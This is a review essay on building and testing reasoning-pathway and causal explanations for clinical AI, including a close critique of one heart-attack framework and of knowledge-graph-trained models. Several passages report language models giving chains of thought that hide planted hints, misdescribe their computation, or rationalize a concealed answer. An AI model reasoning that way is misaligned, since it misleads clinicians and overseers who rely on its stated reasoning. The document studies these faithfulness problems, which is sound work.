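# Reasoning-pathway and causal explanations for clinical AI: how they are built and how they have been tested

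## What is explained, and what counts as a test

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that estimates something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or the chance of dying within a month. Most clinical AI systems are statistical models that developers fit to past patients' records, scans or heart tracings. The more accurate models often combine so many inputs in such complex ways that nobody can tell from reading the model why one patient scored high and another low. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to explain these results. Its explanations include heatmaps laid over a scan, ranked lists of the inputs that mattered, and reasoning pathways, which go step by step from a patient's findings, through the workings of a disease, to the diagnosis or prediction.

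A large language model, a program that generates text one word-fragment at a time, can write reasoning steps before or alongside its answer. Researchers call this text its chain-of-thought. Other systems add the steps after making the prediction, often by tracing a route through a knowledge graph, a network of medical concepts joined by relations such as "causes" or "is a symptom of". An explanation that a separate procedure produces after the output is called a post-hoc explanation.

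Feature-attribution scores are an older alternative to reasoning pathways. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP gives each input a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for this patient. They show that a high troponin level (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle into the blood) pushed the score up, but not how a patient's risk factors lead to the diagnosis through biological mechanisms. *A Reasoning Pathway Explanation Framework for Clinical AI* aims to supply that explanation. Zafari, Soliman and colleagues (2026), in *The Need to Move Beyond Explainability Toward Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call for something similar in mammography, with staged reasoning that follows the radiologist's workflow.

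### The patient and the model

A reasoning-pathway or causal explanation can describe either the patient's disease or how the software arrived at its output. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an essay from CHAI, a research hub on causality in healthcare AI, gives a good example of how easily a reader can confuse the two. A model flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, and an explanation tool lists low blood pressure as the leading contributor. The tool has only identified an input that the model used, but a reader would naturally infer that sepsis has made the patient's blood pressure drop. That may well be true, and it would be urgent if it were.

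The same essay gives an example in which the cause of a model's classification is not the cause of the disease. The model correctly classifies a brain scan as showing a tumour, and a tool called ReX highlights the eyeball as the part of the image that was sufficient to produce that classification.

A causal claim can be about the patient or about the model. Claims about the patient include that smoking damages arteries or that a drug lowers a fever, and causal graphs, which have arrows from causes to effects, usually represent claims of this kind. A causal claim about the model is that changing some input or internal component would change the output. Either kind of claim can be true while the other is false. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects sentences from published papers that confuse the two, such as "Feature i is more important than feature j for the underlying phenomenon",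 and points out that no standard attribution method supports such a sentence without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

*Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of gallbladder surgery, discusses a model that Ma and colleagues built to predict gangrene of the gallbladder. SHAP ranked low blood potassium or sodium among the model's important inputs, and 87.7% of the patients with gangrene had it, compared with 48.1% of the others. The review calls this a "model-associated predictor" rather than a new risk factor, because the low levels might reflect how ill the patients already were, what treatment they had received, or when their blood was drawn.

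Some systems merge the two by design. In the bedside alerting system of *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, software computes SHAP values for 86 inputs and passes the five largest to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which writes a narrative for the doctor. The developers describe the result as a "physiologically grounded reason" for the alert. The SHAP values come from the predictor, but any physiology connecting them comes from the language model, which had no part in computing the risk score. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation as evidence taken from the model plus an interpretation of that evidence, which can be wrong even when the evidence is correct.

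### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms, "plausible" and "faithful", come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which covers language-processing software in general. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper's clearest example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that developers train on human-written explanations and add to a finished model. The generator learns to write convincing explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to how the model works.

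Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where it disagrees with the model. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases.

A model small enough to see through makes this concrete. Suppose the risk of a heart attack is

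$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-4+5T+2W)}}$$

where $T$ is 1 if troponin is high and $W$ is 1 if the patient is on a cardiac ward. (For "high", the consensus definition quoted in the Monarch Initiative's *Myocardial Infarction* uses the 99th centile of a normal reference population.) A smoker with high troponin on that ward has a sum of 3 in the exponent and a risk of 0.95. Along with the score comes a pathway: smoking, atherosclerosis (fatty deposits in the artery walls), rupture of one of those deposits, death of heart muscle, high troponin, heart attack.

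| Change to the input | Sum | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.95 |
| Patient does not smoke | 3 | 0.95 |
| Troponin is normal | −2 | 0.12 |
| Patient is not on the ward | 1 | 0.73 |
| Troponin is normal and patient is not on the ward | −4 | 0.02 |

A cardiologist would find little to correct in the pathway, but it is partly wrong as an account of the formula. It rightly includes troponin, since the risk falls sharply without it. It also includes smoking, the deposits and the rupture, although the formula has no term for any of them. It omits the ward, which contributes 0.22 of the risk. The ward is a stand-in for somebody's earlier suspicion of heart trouble. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that this kind of unmeasured proxy may lie behind a high SHAP value. If a patient is put on the cardiac ward because the other wards are full, the calculated risk still goes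 up, and a doctor relying on the pathway would not know why.

The last arrow is the only one that is causal in the model, where high troponin produces the high score. It is also the least plausible as a cause in the patient, because dying heart muscle releases troponin, which makes it a sign of the heart attack rather than a cause.

SHAP can be applied to the same patient, using someone with normal troponin and off the ward as the reference (the real method averages over many patients). Adding high troponin first raises the risk from 0.02 to 0.73, and adding it after the ward raises it from 0.12 to 0.95. SHAP averages the two increases, so troponin's score is 0.77. The same calculation gives 0.16 for the ward and zero for smoking. These scores are much duller to read than the pathway, but they include the ward. Each score is an average over orderings, though readers often mistake it for the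 effect of removing a factor. Removing troponin from this patient lowers the risk by 0.83, compared with its score of 0.77.

### Four requirements for a faithful chain

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as a correct, simplified causal model of the computation. The explanation may omit detail, but it must identify the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they combined. The paper breaks this down into four requirements, which are meant for chain-of-thought but can also be applied to the toy pathway.

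*Causal relevance* means that the steps affect the answer. If negating a step leaves the answer unchanged, that step is not causally relevant, as with smoking in the toy model.

*Causal dependence* means that the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning, not from something the reasoning hides. In their example, a question about a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, and the model copies the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. In the heart-attack example, the score exists before the pathway, so it cannot depend on the written steps. It depends on troponin, which the steps happen to include.

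*Completeness* means disclosing every factor that was critical to the outcome. The missing ward breaks it.

*Soundness* means meeting the normal standards of good reasoning, such as logical correctness. Apart from its last arrow, the toy pathway meets these standards well, which is why it would convince people.

Soundness fits awkwardly among the four requirements. Barez and colleagues call the four jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging explanations this way. They say an explanation method has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, so nobody should grade faithfulness against what the model ought to have done. That seems the better view for medicine, with soundness treated as a goal for the model itself. An accurate explanation of the toy model would have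 to include "and the patient is on the cardiac ward", which is poor medical reasoning but correctly describes the model.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test is a structural check, which examines the explanation without testing the model. A reviewer might check that a medical knowledge graph contains each arrow, that the cited paper exists, and that the stated troponin value matches the patient's record. These checks are valuable because they catch invented mechanisms and false references, but the toy pathway would pass all of them, and no amount of consistency proves that an explanation is faithful. A structural check can occasionally show that a chain is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without comment, so its answer cannot have come from the steps as written.

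Clinicians' ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they can measure nothing more, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring how well people perform with the explanation does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a heatmap that marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the heatmap marked meaningful words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the heatmaps showed how the model reached its answer.

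Ratings also reflect things that have little to do with content. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public said they understood and trusted another attribution method more than SHAP, but when the researchers controlled for format, the advantage seemed to come mostly from a preference for text. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians judged vignettes about ordering blood products before an operation. They accepted the software's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP values or no explanation. This finding is useful to interface designers, but acceptance doesn't show whether the clinical explanation matched the software's computation.

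Input interventions change what goes into the model to test whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The table above lists several. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the general form as erasure, in which deleting the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest should change the decision, and deleting the lowest-ranked parts should not. Interventions can also add to the input. Chen and colleagues put a ready-made answer into the prompt and checked whether the chain-of-thought mentioned it. According to figures that Barez and colleagues cite, two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. A low rate is evidence against the faithfulness of the chain-of-thought, though Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues also cite, think that such tests overstate the problem. A high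 rate shows that the model reports hints, but the test does not check any other step in the chain.

Input interventions can make a model seem to rely on a finding more or less than it does. Deleting a finding may create a patient unlike any in the training data, such as one with an obvious heart attack on the tracing but normal blood tests, and a complicated model may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the finding. Deleting a sentence from a chain-of-thought carries the same risk, because the model would never have written the altered text itself. A model may also have more than one way to reach the same answer. If the toy formula included a second heart enzyme and needed only one of the two to be high, removing either alone would change nothing, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the model used neither.

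In an internal intervention, the researcher finds the internal activity that seems to correspond to a step, suppresses or replaces it, and checks whether the answer changes. The toy model has only three coefficients to test. Setting the ward's coefficient to zero lowers the risk to 0.73, and no coefficient corresponds to "plaque rupture". The same test takes considerable work in a language model, but some failures can be detected only this way. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it drew partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. The model's written account instead described carrying digits, as taught in school. The account was coherent and the answer was right, so reading the text would have raised no suspicion.

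Barez and colleagues call a reasoning chain "causal" if its steps have internal counterparts that affect the answer, but they note that such a chain may still be incomplete. They also list many practical problems with testing for this. An intervention may disturb more than the researcher intended, because language models spread a computation over many components. The fine-grained methods scale poorly, and most of them work on single word fragments, whereas a reasoning step is a phrase or a sentence.

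### The criteria of the FDA authors

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for testing explanation methods for image-reading software. The four researchers who wrote it work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but they state that the scheme represents their views and not the agency's policy. They would test a method for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order, and they set no pass marks.

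Consistency means that the explanation stays the same when the image changes slightly. Testing it is an input intervention in which the tester observes the explanation instead of the output and expects no change. The paper tested consistency on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion, using two heatmap methods. Changing the X-ray dose or rotating the image shifted the heatmaps noticeably, even though the model's accuracy held steady. The paper defines plausibility as agreement with what an expert would mark and measures it as the overlap between the heatmap and the lesion's known position. Under the classification above, this is a structural check because nobody rates the explanations. Testing usefulness requires clinicians, who might do the task with and without the explanation.

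They use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness. They test it by deleting the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and also by scrambling the model's learned weights. If a heatmap looks the same after the scrambling, it cannot have had much to do with what the model had learned. The scrambling test is good at detecting such heatmaps, but a heatmap can change along with the weights and still be a poor guide to them. In one puzzling example, they removed the most highlighted region from an image, and the model's prediction stayed the same while the heatmap changed a lot. They read this as a sign of higher fidelity, but by the logic of the deletion test, an unchanged prediction should count against the heatmap. They concede that accuracy lost after such changes can have several causes.

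The order of the stages is also open to objection. Lago and colleagues put plausibility before fidelity because, they argue, an implausible explanation may offer little insight whatever its connection to the model. Yet they describe a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the image background, and a heatmap that correctly highlights that information. The heatmap has low plausibility but high fidelity, and a hospital would badly want to see it. The same is true of the eyeball and ward examples. A method that faithfully exposes a bad model would be marked down at the second stage, before anyone had tested its fidelity.

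### How common the confusion is

Many earlier studies offered explanations without checking them. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 papers published up to August 2023, in which SHAP was the most common explanation method. Of these papers, 43% did not assess their explanations at all, 37% compared them with earlier literature, 11% asked clinicians and 11% used a statistical measure (a few did two of these). Among the papers that did assess their explanations, Salih and colleagues found only one whose explanations contradicted the evidence used to check them. These checks are weak tests because almost no explanations failed them, and the reviewers note that authors can choose which earlier findings to cite. Most of the studies that consulted experts did not report basic details such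 as the number of experts or their experience.

Those figures are dated, but plausibility is still the usual standard. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models in intensive care, counted 64 studies that reported explanations, mostly using SHAP or similar methods. The explanations often highlighted clinically plausible inputs, but the review cautions that a drug dose or lactate level may simply reflect how sick the patient is.

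Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort them by how heavily they rely on it. The sorting depended on which of a paper's claims would fail if the chains were proved not to reflect the model's computation. GPT-4o judged that a central claim would fail in 217 papers. A human reader who graded 100 of the papers blind came within one level of GPT-4o on 80. The disagreements suggest that GPT-4o overestimated reliance, mostly in papers that used the chains only as a training signal, so the overall figure is probably somewhat high. The researchers added manual checks for medicine and two other high-stakes fields. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 (40%) relied on the chain as an account of the model's computation, though with so few papers the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about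 a quarter to a little over half.

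## Heart attack pathways from a 34-node graph

Yunguo Yu developed the software in *A Reasoning Pathway Explanation Framework for Clinical AI*, a 2026 preprint, for only one condition, heart attack (acute myocardial infarction). When a model predicts a heart attack, the software draws a route to it from the patient's risk factors. Yu then tried to measure the quality of these routes, and the supplement gives enough detail to judge how reliable the measurements are.

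### Building a pathway

The framework centers on a "reasoning graph" with 34 nodes. Yu took its contents from clinical guidelines and the medical literature, not from a predictive model's workings, so an arrow from smoking to damaged artery lining records what cardiologists believe about the disease in general.

The patient records come from MIMIC-III, a public database with names and other identifying details removed. According to *Hierarchical patient-centric caregiver network method for clinical outcomes study*, it covers more than 40,000 patients admitted to critical care at one hospital between 2001 and 2012, and includes vital signs, laboratory results, diagnosis codes, drugs and free-text notes.

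The records and the graph need a common vocabulary, since one doctor may write "heart attack" and another "MI". SNOMED CT is a standard list of clinical concepts, each with its own code and its relations to other concepts. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, links many such vocabularies so that synonyms share one identifier. Mapping words to these codes is messy. When building *Diseasomics*, another medical knowledge graph, its developers ran a standard list of symptoms through a program that looks up UMLS codes. The program returned 65 types of code, including those for proteins, cells and body regions, and the developers had to filter the results down to 240 signs and symptoms.

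Yu's framework also draws on a second graph, LMKG, and matches terms to it by spelling, requiring a "sequence similarity" of at least 0.7. Yu acknowledges that some of the matches are wrong. For example, "hypertension" and "hypotension" score 0.87 on one common measure (twice the number of matching letters, divided by the total number of letters in both words), although one means high blood pressure and the other low. The framework would presumably choose an exact match if there were one, but the graph may not contain the right term. The framework keeps only the LMKG relations labelled "Complication" or "Treatment", but these still add an average of 67 pathways per case, far more than a doctor could read in an emergency. Yu wants them clearly labelled as hypotheses and kept separate from the pathways that guidelines support.

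The engine puts the steps in time order and attaches evidence to them. One of Yu's examples is a 58-year-old man who smokes and has high blood pressure. His pathway starts with smoking, followed by injury to the artery lining, atherosclerosis, plaque rupture, a clot that completely blocks the artery, and a lack of blood to the heart muscle. This leads to ST elevation, a characteristic change on the heart tracing, and then to STEMI, the type of heart attack defined by that change. Each step cites European or American guidelines. Another example is a 72-year-old woman with diabetes who had nausea and upper abdominal pain instead of the usual chest pain. The model predicted a heart attack with 78% confidence. Her pathway leads from diabetes through a partial clot to raised troponin. A separate link, based on evidence graded as moderate, attributes the abdominal pain to the vagus nerve.

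The first and last findings in these chains are in the patient's record, but most of the middle is inferred. A guideline can support the claim that smoking leads to atherosclerosis without showing that a plaque ruptured in this man. A rupture is likely when there is ST elevation, but heart muscle can also die without one if the blood supply falls short of what the heart needs, as in shock or severe blood loss. Such shortfalls are common in critical care units, where the MIMIC-III patients were treated. A pathway from this graph could therefore be wrong about what happened in the patient, as well as about how the model reached its prediction.

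### The smoking estimate and the word "causal"

The framework also produces what-if estimates. It calculated that quitting smoking would lower the 58-year-old man's probability of a heart attack from 88% to 35%, a relative reduction of 60%. Yu describes this calculation as a heuristic that subtracts an importance weight. The reduction falls within the range from the cohort studies Yu uses for comparison, in which quitting cut the risk by about 50–65% within one to three years.

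The agreement means very little because the two figures measure different things. The cohort studies counted how many people went on to have a heart attack, while the 88% is the probability that a man with ST elevation is having one now. If he had quit smoking two years ago and arrived with the same tracing, a doctor would hardly change the diagnosis. Subtracting a weight also cannot show whether the model's output would change.

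Judea Pearl's hierarchy sorts questions into three levels, which *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) explains clearly. The lowest level is association, written $P(Y \mid X)$, such as how common heart attacks are among smokers. The next is intervention, written $P(Y \mid do(X))$, such as how common heart attacks would be if everyone stopped smoking. The two differ whenever something else, such as poverty, affects both smoking and the heart. The highest level is counterfactuals, such as whether a particular man would have had his heart attack if he had quit. Answering that requires inferring what is particular to him from what did happen, then changing his smoking in the model and recalculating. Data from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one without extra causal assumptions.

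Yu places the framework at the first two levels. The second level is hard to accept because, according to the same part of the supplement, the framework uses neither do-calculus (Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions) nor adjustment for confounders (outside factors that distort comparisons). The graph could supply some of the causal assumptions, but the 35% was not calculated as the effect of an intervention.

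In March 2026 a research website listed *A Causal Explanation Framework for Clinical AI* (Yu, 2026), subtitled "Methods and Technical Evaluation". This is very probably an earlier version of the same work, since the author is the same and the titles are nearly identical, but the listing has no abstract to compare. In the current title, "reasoning pathway" replaces "causal", and "technical" is gone from the subtitle, perhaps because Yu added the physicians' ratings later. Yu now opens the supplement by explaining that the pathways are "clinically plausible" and are not formally identified causal relationships. The more cautious wording is a real improvement, given that Mesinovic and colleagues warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal terms without the evidence to support them.

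### A metric tested on flawed pathways

Yu evaluated the framework on 100 heart attack cases drawn from only 16 starting points: 13 independent MIMIC-III patients and three exemplars. Yu generated the other 87 cases, called "expanded" cases, from the three exemplars by shifting the age by up to ten years, sometimes changing sex or race, switching some risk factors on or off, and multiplying troponin by a factor between 0.5 and 2. No clinician checked whether the resulting patients were believable, and Yu did not rule out unlikely combinations of risk factors.

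Yu scored the pathways on six structural metrics. Some scores were exactly 1.00 ± 0.00 on the expanded cases, which Yu reasonably treats as confirmation that the software builds the pathways as designed. The main result is a score of 0.85 ± 0.01 for "pathway-prediction consistency". The abstract and supplement give no formula for this metric, but its name suggests that it measures how well the pathway agrees with the model's prediction. The narrow spread is unsurprising because most of the cases are variations on the same three patients.

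Yu then tested whether each of the six metrics could distinguish deliberately flawed pathways from genuine ones. Five could not, so a perfect score on any of those five is no evidence that a pathway is good. More evaluations should test their metrics this way, because the checks that Salih and colleagues reviewed rarely counted against an explanation.

Consistency was the exception, with an AUC of 0.81. In a randomly chosen pair of one genuine and one flawed pathway, the genuine one would have the higher score about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That leaves too many errors for a hospital to use the score to screen out bad explanations. If the ±0.01 is the spread between cases, nearly all the genuine pathways scored close to 0.85, and an AUC of 0.81 then implies that between a fifth and two-fifths of the flawed ones scored about as high or higher.

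The flawed pathway that Yu showed to physicians had reversed reasoning and misleading counterfactuals. If the other flawed pathways were similar, the test shows that the metric can often detect medical errors. Testing whether it can detect unfaithfulness would require pathways that are medically correct but wrong about the model. Yu could train a predictor on only age and hospital ward, then run the engine on its predictions. If consistency stayed at 0.85, the metric would have failed to detect that the predictor used none of the disease mechanisms in the pathway.

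### Three physicians and eleven pathways

Three physicians at one institution rated 11 pathways from 1 to 5 on five aspects of clinical quality. The flawed control averaged 2.13 and the ten genuine cases 3.92. Splitting the genuine cases by origin gives a less comfortable picture:

| Origin of the case | Pathways | Mean score | Range of case means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | 3 | 4.38 | 4.00–4.73 |
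| Expanded from an exemplar | 4 | 4.20 | 4.07–4.33 |
| Independent patient | 3 | 3.09 | 3.00–3.20 |
| Flawed control | 1 | 2.13 | – |

The independent patients are the study's closest match to real use, and their pathways scored nearer to the deliberately broken one than to the exemplars. All 21 of the physicians' comments on the exemplar and expanded cases were favourable, while all nine on the independent cases asked for more evidence or information, or warned that something might be missing. A 34-node graph may be too small for patients it was not built around.

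The physicians' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.83. The ICC is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between cases rather than disagreement between raters, so 1 is perfect agreement. It rises when the cases differ greatly. Recalculating it from the published case scores gives 0.85 for all 11 pathways but only about 0.2 for the seven exemplar and expanded ones. The physicians agreed that the control was worst and the independent cases next worst. They agreed on little else, but the other seven pathways scored so alike that there were few differences to agree on.

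The three physicians in *A Reasoning Pathway Explanation Framework for Clinical AI* saw only one flawed explanation, although the abstract concludes that they "consistently rejected flawed explanations". All three flagged it as a safety concern, though one wrote only that the pathway "may be incorrect". The study was not blinded, and every physician read the cases in the same order. The flawed explanation was a control, and its identifier in the supplement contains the letters CTRL, which would have been a strong hint if the physicians saw it. None of them raised a safety concern about the ten genuine pathways, but with so few, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as about one in four.

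### The comparison with BioBERT and SHAP

Yu compared the pathways with the output of SHAP and of BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. For the woman with diabetes, BioBERT found similar cases with abdominal symptoms, and SHAP ranked raised troponin and diabetes as the top features. Yu correctly objects that neither could explain how diabetes leads to a heart attack, but the comparison tests for an ability that only the pathway method was designed to have.

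A bigger problem is that Yu computed the SHAP values on a stand-in model, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), trained on 5,038 heart attack admissions and 5,000 heart failure admissions. Its AUC was 0.621, so given one patient of each kind, it would pick out the heart attack only 62% of the time. The SHAP values explain this forest's predictions, and may have nothing to do with the model that gave the woman a 78% chance of a heart attack. According to the supplement, the forest also used only demographics and other illnesses, so it had no troponin value to rank, yet troponin tops the list in the example. Either the example came from another model or one of the two descriptions is wrong.

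### Rerunning the predictor

Yu acknowledges that the framework is post-hoc, that its pathways "may not reflect the model's actual computational process", and that tests of faithfulness are still to come. Agreement between pathway and prediction cannot replace those tests, because an engine that works backwards from a diagnosis will produce a pathway that agrees with it whatever the model did. It would produce the same pathway for two models that reached the same diagnosis in different ways.

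The most direct input intervention would be to change "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the 58-year-old man's record, leave everything else the same, including his heart tracing, and run the model again. The tester could compare the result with the framework's figure of 35%. If the model still returns 88%, either smoking played no part in its calculation for this man or something else in his record made up for the change. The tester could then restore the smoking and remove the ST elevation. Changing inputs that the pathway leaves out, such as the ward or the hour of the blood test, would also be useful, since a complete explanation implies that these have no effect. Input interventions can't directly test the steps in between, such as plaque rupture, because those steps aren't inputs to the model.

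Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that would extend this to many patients. Comprehensiveness quantifies the erasure test as the change in the prediction when the top-ranked findings are removed, and sufficiency is how well the prediction holds up with only those findings. Removing randomly chosen findings as well would give a baseline, because any gap in a record may shift the output. Yu already has much of the material, since the 87 expanded cases were made by editing patient cases. The test would require making one edit at a time and recording the model's output before and after each.

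It would also need patients who are not having heart attacks. In forward simulation, a test Jacovi and Goldberg mention, people try to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. On Yu's cases, anyone could get a perfect score by answering "heart attack" every time.

False alarms matter most in practice. Heart failure can also raise troponin, and a model could mistake it for a heart attack in a patient with diabetes. The engine could presumably then draw a pathway from the diabetes through plaque rupture to the wrong diagnosis, and cite guidelines to support it. In earlier work on 6,689 cardiovascular cases from MIMIC-III, Yu, Gomez-Cabello and Haider reported an override rate of 73.9% for AI diagnoses with minimal transparency and 49.3% for those with moderate transparency. If a pathway has the same effect on doctors, they would be less likely to override the false alarm.

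## Language models trained to explain along knowledge-graph paths

Yu's software draws a pathway for a prediction that another model has already made. A language model can instead learn to write the pathway itself and then give its prediction. In *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to do this. The models read the diagnosis codes from one hospital visit, predict whether the patient will have a particular disease at the next, and justify the prediction with paths through the knowledge graph PrimeKG.

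PrimeKG is a knowledge graph that connects diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes. *RAM-EHR* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a merger of 20 biomedical sources covering 17,080 diseases. In a graph that large, most pairs of conditions probably have some route between them, so a large part of the work is choosing which routes to use.

### From diagnosis codes to training text

Wang and colleagues predict ten diseases, including pneumonia, chronic kidney disease and heart attack, using 12,353 pairs of consecutive visits from MIMIC-III, the critical care database that Yu also used. Each visit is a list of ICD-9 codes, the standard numbers assigned to diagnoses, and the data contain 7,423 different codes. The running example here is a hypothetical man whose codes include a heart attack, coronary atherosclerosis and diabetes. The task is to predict whether his next visit will also record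 a heart attack.

The software first matches codes to nodes in the graph. If a code's description is identical to a node's name, the software chooses that node. Otherwise, an embedding model turns both texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and the software chooses the closest node if the similarity is above 0.85. For example, "Acute myocardial infarction" might be matched to a node called "myocardial infarction". GPT-4o then reviews every match and confirms, corrects or rejects it. Comparing meanings is safer than comparing spellings, which is what Yu's framework does, but the final check depends on a language model's judgement. The process yields 1,513 mapped features.

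GPT-4o next receives the disease's name and all 1,513 features, and picks the eight most relevant to predicting the disease. For heart attack, these could well include coronary atherosclerosis and diabetes. A search then finds the shortest paths of at most five hops from each of the eight to the disease (a hop is one relation in the graph), and GPT-4o keeps up to five paths.

Wang and colleagues use the shortest paths to keep only the most immediate relations, but a short path may not explain much. Two diseases could be two hops apart because the same drug treats both, which wouldn't help a doctor understand how one leads to the other. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project, used nearly the same steps to generate explanations for medical exam questions. One of its paths is more useful, linking "difficulty walking" to "ataxia" (poor coordination) and then to "medulloblastoma"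 (a brain tumour).

At this stage, the routes are the same for every patient assessed for heart attack, and patients differ only in which of the eight features they have. A route alone therefore cannot explain why one patient is at higher risk than another.

GPT-4o then writes the chain-of-thought, the first step that uses the patient's own data. It receives the man's codes, the relevant features he has and lacks, the knowledge-graph routes, and the true outcome at his next visit. The chain must end in Yes or No, and Wang and colleagues keep it only if that answer is correct. They then fine-tune (train further) two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-7B, on the kept chains. Creating the chains cost about $100. At test time, each small model receives the codes and the graph evidence, but not the outcome.

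### Explanations written with the outcome in view

The most questionable design choice is including the true outcome in the prompt. GPT-4o only has to argue for the answer the prompt supplies, not predict it. Wang and colleagues evidently recognized this problem. They instruct GPT-4o to reason as if it were deciding independently, not to assume that the given answer is correct, and never to mention that it was given one. If its conclusion contradicts the answer, it should write something like "Wait, there might be something wrong" and refine its response.

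The prompt also contains medical rules, one of which is to predict No for acute conditions such as heart attack unless the record shows that the problem is ongoing or recurrent. Suppose the man has another heart attack at his next visit, with nothing in his earlier codes to suggest it. The rule gives No but the supplied answer is Yes, so GPT-4o has to go back and find reasons for Yes. The result would read like a doctor reconsidering the case, but the change would come from the supplied answer, which the text conceals. If GPT-4o follows the rule instead, the filter discards the chain. The small model is therefore never trained on sensible arguments that turned out to be wrong, although these are common in medicine.

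The filter is weak because GPT-4o can pass it by copying the answer. Wu and colleagues also showed GPT-4o the answer while it wrote, but they used a stricter filter, in which a model had to answer the question using only the finished chain. This reduced about 45,000 chains to 32,682. Such a filter removes chains that don't support their conclusions, but a one-sided argument would still pass because it supports its conclusion well. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) concludes more generally that observation alone cannot distinguish a rationale that caused the answer from one that a model constructed afterwards.

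Writing explanations from known answers is an established training technique, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) called "rationalization" in *STaR*. Their model first attempted each question unaided, and they supplied the answer only where it had failed. On a set of commonsense questions, the unaided attempts provided explanations for 78.2% of the training data, and rationalization added another 8.5%. Wang and colleagues instead supply the answer every time. Zelikman and colleagues also warned that yes-or-no tasks let many poor explanations through, because a model will often be right by chance. All of the questions in the MIMIC-III task are yes-or-no.

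Telling a model to hide the answer may not help either. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much more predictable each next word became when the model could see the answer. Telling the model to hide the answer until the end slightly reduced the wording that its explanations shared with the answer, but the answer's influence on the writing rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. Their questions came from general chatbot use and had long answers. The hidden answer here is a single word, so the effect might be smaller, although one word is enough to determine which side the explanation will argue.

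### What the small model learns from them

Write $x$ for a patient's codes and $r$ for an explanation. GPT-4o produces explanations that depend on both the codes and the outcome, but the small model has to produce them from the codes alone. If it learned its training data perfectly, and the filter removed nothing, it would write explanations with the probabilities

$$p(r \mid x) = p(\text{yes} \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, \text{yes}) + p(\text{no} \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, \text{no})$$

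If 30% of patients with the man's exact codes have a heart attack at their next visit, a student model that fit its training data perfectly would write GPT-4o's argument for Yes in 30% of attempts and its argument for No in the other 70%. A system that guessed the outcome first and then argued for its guess would behave the same way. The formula doesn't show that the model works this way internally, but the training doesn't favor a method in which the stated evidence determines the answer.

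The explanation may still affect the prediction. The small model writes its steps before its answer, and once it has written three sentences about chronic heart disease, it is likely to answer Yes. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that models trained on the written reasoning of stronger ones depend heavily on their own steps and often change their answers after writing them. It also found that a chain of thought can influence an answer while misdescribing the reasoning behind it. The small model's steps could easily do the same, leading it to answer Yes while omitting what made that answer more likely in the first place.

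The model may have learned more than a style. GPT-4o would probably have written many of the same chains without being given the answer, and its rules about persistence are medically sensible. Chronic kidney disease seldom disappears between visits, while pneumonia usually does. A model could do quite well by learning to check whether the disease is already in the codes and whether it tends to last. If this model does that, the check would be the useful part of its explanation, and the path through PrimeKG would add nothing. Deleting the disease's own code from the earlier visit and rerunning the model would be an easy way to test this.

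### The case for the graph

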